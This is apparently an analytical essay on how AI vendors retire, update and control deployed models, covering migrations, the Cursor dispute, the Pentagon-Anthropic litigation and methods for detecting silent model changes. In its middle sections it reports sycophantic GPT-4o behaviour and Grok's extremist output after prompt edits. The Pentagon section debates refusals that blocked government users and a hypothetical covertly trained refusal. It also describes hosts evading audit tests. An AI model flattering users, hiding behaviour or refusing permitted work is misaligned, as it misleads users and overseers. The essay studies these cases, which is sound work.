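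Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Frozen weights don't degrade, so a retired model could run next year exactly as it did last year if someone supplied the computers. OpenAI says some developers may be able to get dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, and tells them to contact its sales team.

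When a vendor retires a base model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. For an insurer using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, OpenAI recommends moving to GPT-6 Luna, but it will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs eight days before it shuts GPT-4.1 down. The insurer would have to put what it taught the old model into prompts or fine-tune a new model elsewhere.

### What it takes to move

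A customer that has to replace a model must at least test the new one on its own work. It may also need to rewrite its prompts, get the new model approved internally and retrain its staff. Eddy (2026), in *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price*, lists such costs but doesn't measure them. An analyst he quotes says adding AI makes updating old software ten times harder, but that number sounds like a figure of speech.

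The customer-service software company Verint has described one migration in detail. Its system answers questions from call-center staff in about 5.3 million chats a month, and it ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, say that the company faces this about every twelve months and that it affects every product built on the model. Verint first had to rule out models that failed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in its customers' regions. Eleven models passed, but Verint then dropped two OpenAI models with open weights because they could not reliably produce the format the software required.

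Testing the rest was harder than it sounds, because even a good automatic grader makes mistakes. Three people first marked 146 answers by hand to find out how often the graders were right. On Verint's own test questions, the best grader passed about 90% of correct answers, but it also passed about 38% of wrong ones. If p is the true share of correct answers, then:

share passed = 0.905p + 0.375(1 − p)

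A model that passes the test 80% of the time is correct about 80% of the time, but one that passes 85% of the time is correct about 90% of the time. Small differences in test score therefore correspond to differences in quality nearly twice as large, and chance errors in the score are magnified in the same proportion. Verint used a Bayesian method that accounts for this uncertainty.

Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open model, for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. It expected at least the same quality at lower cost. Claude 4.5 Haiku had given the most accurate answers, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region. Verint also tried three ways of adapting its old prompt to Nova 2 Lite, and none produced a clear improvement. Hooker's complaint about instructions that stop working therefore doesn't hold everywhere, though an old prompt may work unusually well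 here because the model answers from documents it is given.

Casey and colleagues give no total for money or staff time, but *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports how long the work took at the software company Tursio. Its first migration lasted a couple of months, which would use up all of Anthropic's minimum notice. A standard procedure with a fixed set of tests later cut the time to a couple of weeks.

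The recommended replacement can change while the customer is testing. When the developer asked about gpt-5-mini, the suggested successor was GPT-5.4 mini, but by November 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI was also closing its service for storing and running tests on 30 November, eleven days before GPT-5's shutdown, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them as well as change models.

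Kim searched a much larger number of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced a retired model. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of the late changes by hand and judged that 40% were repairs to something in use, while 45% looked like planned changes with no sign of a failure, so the 82% is not the share of applications that broke. Still, some failures went unnoticed for weeks. One program for identifying dog breeds hid the error and labeled every dog a golden retriever.

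Most of the changes were small. Applications that only sent prompts typically needed 6 new lines of code, compared with 693 for fine-tuned ones, though Kim found only 62 fine-tuned applications. Counting lines of code also misses most of the work Verint had to do, and public code on GitHub probably overrepresents small projects that can change a model's name without much testing. Of the changes that named the new model, only 8% moved to a different vendor. Staying with the same vendor may be the easiest option for a project that needs only six new lines.

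Longer notice seems to help. Kim's estimate implies that doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late move by about 60%. Much of this effect may come from OpenAI's Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, which had a year's notice and only 13% late moves. Kim points out that leaving it meant rewriting code, which may itself have made people plan ahead. OpenAI gave six months' notice for a preview version of GPT-4 that could read images, but 97% of moves off it were late. Six months would give a careful company time to test, but many developers evidently don't use the time they have.

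### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought it back for those who paid. AI CERTs reports that OpenAI announced a second removal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February.

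Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were attached to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes 1,482 posts from the campaign to save the model, about 27% of which expressed an emotional bond with it. Many posters also objected to losing the choice, including one who wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar pleas in Japanese and English. These quotes come from people who cared enough to protest, so we can't use them to estimate how many users felt this way.

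The campaign won users about six more months of GPT-4o. They had no contract entitling them to the model and no copy of its weights, but they could complain in public, and paying users could cancel. It also helped that the weights were frozen, so OpenAI could bring back the same model people missed. A model that had kept learning might have drifted away from what they liked. By February, users' pressure could no longer get them more than about two weeks' notice.

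Developers who had pinned a version did better than app users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* said that developers had about three months to migrate, but that deadline can't have applied to every version, because OpenAI's own list shows two dated versions running until 14 January 2027. A developer on either of those could keep using GPT-4o for eleven months after it disappeared from the app. The weights were frozen for both groups, but OpenAI ran them longer for the developers.

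### An invented example: owning a copy and renting one

Suppose two insurers, Ash and Elm, each use a model to decide claims, and each model gets 920 right on the same set of 1,000 old claims. Ash has downloaded an open model and runs it on its own servers. Elm rents a closed model from a vendor and has pinned a dated version.

In September, both suppliers release a new version. It decides 940 of every 1,000 claims correctly, a net gain of 20 over the old version, but it refuses 25 valid claims for burst pipes that the old version paid. Ash would rather not explain those refusals to claimants, so it keeps the old model. It gives up the net gain, but there are no other consequences. Elm makes the same choice for the same reason, and at first it gets the same result.

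On 1 October, Elm's vendor gives 60 days' notice. Ash has no deadline, but Elm has until 30 November to correct the burst-pipe problem with a better prompt, find another vendor, or send those claims back to human adjusters. If Elm does nothing, its requests will fail.

Only Elm has to move, because the vendor runs Elm's model. Freezing doesn't explain the difference, since both models are frozen. Even if Elm's model had learned from its claims every day on the vendor's servers, the vendor could still shut it down, and Elm could also lose what the model had learned. Renting an open model from a hosting company would give Elm more control than it has now, but less than running the model itself. DigitalOcean, for example, gives customers 14 days' notice before it retires a hosted model, though it may adjust this for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is very short,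 but with open weights Elm could at least run the same model elsewhere.

Freezing does give Ash more to lose by refusing updates. Its model won't improve unless Ash retrains it, so it falls further behind with each new version Ash refuses. This may hardly matter in the first year but could matter a lot by the fifth. If the model could learn from Ash's own claims, refusing an update would be less of a disadvantage.

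When a vendor forces a model's retirement, nearly all of the vendor's leverage comes from hosting the model. Freezing the weights puts slower pressure on customers to accept the next version, even if they own their copies. It also gives them some protection, because a pinned version stays the same only while its weights are frozen.

### Cutting off one customer

Retiring a model takes it away from everyone, but a vendor can also cut off a single customer, as OpenAI planned to do to Cursor. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding-tool company, in mid-August 2026. Cursor's custom contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and on 28 August OpenAI said it would do so.

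It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, 76 days later, and said this was the longest notice the contract provided. Users of GPT-5 got 183 days before its retirement. A negotiated contract can therefore give a large customer less notice than OpenAI's public policy gives a small one, because that policy covers model retirements and not the end of a business relationship.

Because of its experience with Elon Musk's companies, OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

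OpenAI also had a commercial interest, because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. IDC argues in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. It also notes that developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. The plan would therefore have hurt Cursor as a seller of those models more than it hurt developers willing to set up an account.

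None of this required new weights or a retirement. Pinning a version would not have helped, because pinning only works for customers who still have access.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, Clubic reports. The agreement of 2 December expanded the old arrangement. According to Reuters, it gives the product, now called Grok Build, access to the GPT-6 family, including the more capable Astra models that OpenAI had meant to withhold. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

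OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats two guesses from TechCrunch, that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular coding tool before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data center space to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed either. If they are right, SpaceX kept its access because it had something OpenAI wanted, which an insurer with an ordinary account would not have.

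## What happens when a vendor changes a model for everyone at once?

OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor would have affected one company and the developers who bought OpenAI's models through it. Changing a model can affect everyone who uses it, sometimes within a day. A bad change causes problems for all of them at the same time, though the vendor can also fix it for everyone at once.

### Why one change travels so far

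A popular model runs on many machines at once, all loaded with the same weights. Those weights process every customer's input, so if the vendor loads new weights onto the machines, every customer's later answers come from the new weights.

Sharing a model makes failures happen at the same time, but it doesn't make them more common. Suppose ten insurers each face a 5% chance per year that an update will spoil their claims decisions. Together they average half a failure a year (10 × 0.05), whether or not they share a model. If all ten rent the same model, they fail together about one year in twenty. If each uses a different model and the faults are unrelated, at least one insurer fails in about four years out of ten, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.05¹⁰, or roughly one in ten trillion.

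Several things limit the effect of a change. A customer with a pinned version keeps the old weights until the shutdown date, and a customer with its own copy can keep them for as long as it likes. Vendors often try a change on a small group first. Customers also give the model different instructions and tasks, so a fault that appears only in long conversations won't affect an insurer that sends one claim at a time.

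A fault in a vendor's servers can cause problems for some customers while others using the same model notice nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Pinning the model version would not have prevented these errors, because the bug did not affect the model's weights.

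### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI makes such updates partly by reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

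Some invented scores illustrate how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up a share s of the total reward:

honest = 0.8(1 − s) + 0.5s

flattering = 0.6(1 − s) + 0.9s

When s is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.71 and the flattering answer scores 0.69. Raising s to 0.4 changes those scores to 0.68 and 0.72, so training starts to push the model toward flattery. A modest change in the training setup can therefore reverse what the model learns.

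OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But people often like compliments, and the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that had helped train the model, so it was badly suited to catching sycophancy. A small trial protects other users only from faults that its participants would complain about. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the favorable test and trial results than to the testers' concerns and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

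OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI edited the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that on Tuesday the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

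OpenAI did not publish a count of the people who used the faulty version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published by OpenAI, gives only ChatGPT's total weekly users, 500 million. Some of them would not have opened the app during those few days, and some would have been using another model. But if only one in ten used the flattering version, that was 50 million people.

This was a clear example of update control, because ChatGPT users couldn't stay on the old weights. In response, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat bad behavior as grounds for blocking a release, and to let volunteers try some versions early. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI still decides whether a version passes.

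### Changing Grok without retraining it

A vendor can cause the same kind of trouble without changing the model's weights. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed its hidden instructions to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok then began telling people who had asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory.

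xAI called the change unauthorized and said that it had got around the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that xAI restored the old instructions, promised to monitor Grok around the clock, and said it would publish its system prompts, as these hidden instructions are called.

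Grok went wrong again after an update late on 7 July. xAI had changed some code that fed instructions to the bot, and the change brought back old lines that the company had meant to retire. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the lines xAI blamed, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. In a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown*, the company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

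Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published. The Decoder also describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. That suggests xAI had other ways of steering the answers. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to disclose those as well.

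If xAI's explanations are right, both incidents were cases of instruction control, so they add little to the case against freezing. They do suggest that editing a model's instructions, the easiest way to change it for everyone, is also the hardest to guard. Retraining GPT-4o took planning, data and several rounds of tests, whereas one person with access could redirect Grok overnight by editing a few lines of text.

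### Slower faults in 2026

The faults discovered in 2026 were less dramatic but took longer to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, made between March and April, that worsened Claude Code. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It introduced a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. It also added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered performance by 3% in a later test. None of these changes altered the models' weights or affected customers who used the models through Anthropic's standard developer API.

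Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed random. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and it took more than a week to find.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how training built a habit of mentioning goblins into its models' weights. In ChatGPT, use of the word rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The company traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. During training, one reward signal had favored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers to train later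 models, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI rewarded a preference for goblins in a setting that a small minority of its users had chosen. The preference spread to people who had never chosen that setting, and it persisted from one version to the next. Goblins are harmless, but a worse habit could spread the same way.

### How outsiders measure a change

The best-known early attempt to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the paper's first version, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

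All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that couldn't do any mathematics would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader objection in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They argued that a model's abilities come mostly from its long initial training, while later fine-tuning can easily change how it responds to a given prompt. In their view, the study had found changed behavior but no evidence of lost ability.

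A later edition of the study added 500 numbers that were not prime. On this test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Always answering "not prime" would score 50%, and the June version of GPT-4 gave that answer almost every time. The March version could tell the numbers apart, at least when the prompt asked it to think step by step. GPT-4's average response to that prompt fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June because it had stopped writing out the steps.

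This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, since a differently worded prompt might have brought the steps back. But a company whose software depended on the March prompt would have gotten wrong answers until it found the new wording. It could also have kept using the March version, because OpenAI offered both versions under dated names.

A pin is a promise about weights on someone else's computer, and customers have no practical way to confirm it, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out. They developed a cheap test. At each step a model gives every possible next token a probability, and some vendors will return the logarithms of the highest ones. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records those numbers. After doing this several times before and after a suspected change, it averages the values for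 each token and works out the typical gap:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

Here n is the number of different tokens. For example, if two tokens average −0.50 and −2.00 in March and −0.62 and −1.90 in April, S is (0.12 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.11. The values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because each request shares a machine with other people's requests. So the program mixes the March and April readings together, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a gap that big. If random splits almost never produce one, something has changed.

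In trials on small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares the text of answers. It was less effective at detecting LoRA adapters, as were the other methods.

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. The 14 models they followed at the hosting company Fireworks showed nine likely changes in total, or about 2.2 per model per year. At Chutes, another host, 71 models showed eleven, or 0.8 per model per year. A new chip or a software upgrade can also produce a detected change, and the test doesn't distinguish between causes, so these figures don't prove that anyone secretly retrained a model. The test also doesn't measure whether the answers got better or worse.

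Some tests for model changes need the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens, but only 23% of the models that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the model's ordinary output. It looks for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the weights can change which one is more likely. The method performs about as well as those that use the probabilities, and it costs one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text.

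Open weights make checking easier because an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare it with the hosted model, whereas nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) focuses on companies that host open models and could save money by quietly substituting a smaller or compressed one. It requires any such test to resist cheating. A dishonest host could learn to recognize a program that sends "x" every hour and give it the real model.

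### What a customer can notice

Elm, the invented insurer that rents its model, could simply run its own test every night on old claims with known answers. This would tell it something the letter "x" can't, namely whether the model still decides claims properly. But small declines are easy to miss. If the model is right a share p of the time and Elm tests it on n claims, the typical chance error in the result is:

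√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.92 and 100 claims, the chance error is about 2.7 percentage points, so a three-point decline would look like ordinary nightly variation. With 1,000 claims, the chance error falls to about 0.9 points, and the same decline would stand out.

Customers with good records can investigate problems themselves. In an audit of the Claude Code problems, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, examined 6,852 session files and more than 234,000 tool calls (*Mystery solved* (2026)). Her analysis helped turn scattered complaints into a public controversy before Anthropic had explained the cause. Few customers have that many records or someone with the time to study them.

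Customers are much less able to work out why a model has changed. If Elm sees worse decisions on burst pipes, the cause could be new weights, a new hidden instruction or a bug in the servers. A nightly test also won't find behavior that appears only on subjects the test leaves out, and anyone giving a model a secret loyalty would presumably hide it there. Even a customer who detects a change the same day can only complain, rewrite its prompts, or move to another version or vendor.

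### Do several vendors provide real variety?

The arithmetic about the ten insurers depends on the assumption that different models fail for unrelated reasons. This seems roughly right for sudden faults. OpenAI's reward signals didn't affect Claude, and Anthropic's routing bug didn't affect ChatGPT, so a company with a second vendor ready could have switched during either incident.

Models from different vendors may get the same questions wrong even when no vendor has just changed a model. Elliot Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, random wrong guesses would match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they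 came from different companies.

This matters if Elm wants to use one vendor's model to check another's. Suppose each gets 80 of every 1,000 claims wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about six claims. If they shared half their mistakes, both would be wrong on 40, and Elm would see the models agree each time. The overlap on insurance claims may differ from the overlap on test questions, so Elm would have to measure it on its own files. But it would be unwise to assume that models from two vendors make independent mistakes.

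Using several vendors gives customers decent protection against a temporary problem at one company, but much less against mistakes that most models make. Splitting up control over updates would not by itself prevent those shared mistakes, because models can make the same errors even when a different company controls each one.

### The case for central repair

A vendor that can break a model for all its users in a day can sometimes fix it just as quickly. When OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT users did not have to identify the faulty version, download a replacement or test it, and most of them probably never knew about the change. The speed of a fix depends on how soon the vendor finds the cause.

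| Fault | What the vendor had changed | Time from release to repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Weights | About 5 days |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | Instructions and code | 16 hours, by disabling the bot |
| Misrouted Claude requests, 2025 | Servers | 30 days to the first fix, 44 to the last |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning, 2026 | Default setting | 34 days |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness, 2026 | Code | 15 days |
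| Claude Code's short answers, 2026 | Instructions | 4 days |

The claim that vendors repair faults within days is true of half of these cases. Repairing the weights can take even longer if there is no good earlier version to go back to. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin habit, so the new model had it too. The company masked the habit in Codex with an instruction to avoid goblins.

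Copies that customers hold are likely to stay faulty for longer. Suppose Ash, the insurer with its own servers, had downloaded a model with a flaw like GPT-4o's. The developer could publish a corrected version but couldn't install it on Ash's computers, and might not even know that Ash had a copy. Ash would have to hear about the flaw, test the new weights and retrain its adapter. Kim's study of retired models gives some reason to doubt that most customers would hurry, and Ash wouldn't face a shutdown date. A flaw in Qwen could likewise persist in many of its adapted versions, and nobody can recall them all.

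This is an advantage of renting, and a reason against having every customer hold its own weights. The advantage is greatest for faults that nearly everyone would recognize, such as praise for Hitler or gibberish in the middle of an answer, and smaller when customers disagree with the vendor about what needs fixing. OpenAI published a command that lets people run Codex without the instruction against goblins, so those who liked the goblins could have them back. Elm could not restore the old behavior if a new version refused valid claims for burst pipes, because the vendor might regard those refusals as an improvement.

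## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about control of a delivered model?

Elm can't bring back an old version because its vendor runs the model. The Pentagon was better placed to do so because Anthropic had supplied it with a closed model, Claude, to run on military systems that Anthropic could not enter. The two began a dispute in early 2026, and their lawyers were soon arguing about how much control a vendor keeps over a model it has delivered.

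### Two limits on use

U.S. intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that it got through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

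Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

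In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

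On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that he had many other vendors and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over his department. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

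Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, giving them 180 days, almost exactly as much notice as OpenAI gave users of GPT-5.

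Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of them. Judge Lin in California suspended the measures she was reviewing on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. That left Anthropic shut out of new Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

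### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

All of this would require Anthropic to have access to the deployed copy, and Anthropic produced evidence that it doesn't. Its role ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, it can't access the model, change it, shut it down or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. New data doesn't degrade the model either, because its weights are fixed. In terms of y = f(x, w), Anthropic could not change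 the weights w, stop the model f or add anything to the input x.

To change Claude, Anthropic also has to train a new model to replace the old one, whereas a maker of ordinary software might send out a small fix. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the new model and decide whether to approve it. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

This evidence came from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to describe itself as powerless, but the government could have challenged it and didn't. Lin writes that by the summer the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concession covers only the vendor's power, and a cloud company or contractor that runs Claude for the Pentagon may well be able to turn it off.

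The government then relied on a different worry, that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change how Claude behaves before delivering it. This argument is much better, because Anthropic does decide how each version behaves and the military can't determine a model's intentions from its weights. *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that the Pentagon stressed in its appeals court brief how opaque and fast-moving model development is.

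The force of this argument depends on how much testing can find. Suppose Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse, without telling anyone, in one of every thousand realistic situations. The chance that n independent tests all miss this is:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If Claude randomly refused one request in a thousand, a thousand tests would miss the problem about 37% of the time. The Pentagon would need about 3,000 tests to bring that below 5%, which it could easily run. But if Claude refused only on a kind of mission that the testers never tried, no number of tests would reveal it. Lin found that the government's record did not discuss the Pentagon's ability to test Claude before use, or explain why testing would fail to uncover hidden biases.

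### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor, but found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also set aside the designation under section 3252, the law at issue in her case.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, under section 4713, in No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

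| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Bad motive required? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

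The majority's reasoning depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas held that this counts as manipulating the model's design and operation. In his view, the law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he had no reason to doubt that the company acted with "noble intentions".

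Katsas wrote that trained refusals put military operations at risk. He noted that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract terms through training. In his view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

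Anthropic had told the court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". By that reasoning, the military has to keep updating Claude, so it can't avoid Anthropic's choices by keeping a copy it has already tested.

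The incidents behind this fear look like weaker evidence for it in Lin's order. The one set of refusals she discusses occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of a government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to it.

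A trained refusal can cause trouble even if the vendor has no bad intentions. A refusal that Anthropic intended for autonomous weapons could spread, as ChatGPT's goblin habit did, to an air defense system that a human was supervising. But this risk applies to every vendor that trains its models to refuse anything, so it is a weak argument against Anthropic in particular.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had done business with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety. Lin found that the government acted because of the company's public criticism. The two limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and the ban came the day after Amodei published a statement refusing the new terms. On 4 March, a day after the designation,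 Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing that "we are very close here". He is unlikely to have written that if he thought the company might sabotage a weapon. If Lin is right, the fear about future versions was largely an excuse, and the dispute is weaker evidence of how much real customers worry about update control.

In her dissent, Henderson accepted that the Pentagon could refuse to buy from a vendor whose terms it disliked, but not that it could use this law to do so. She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

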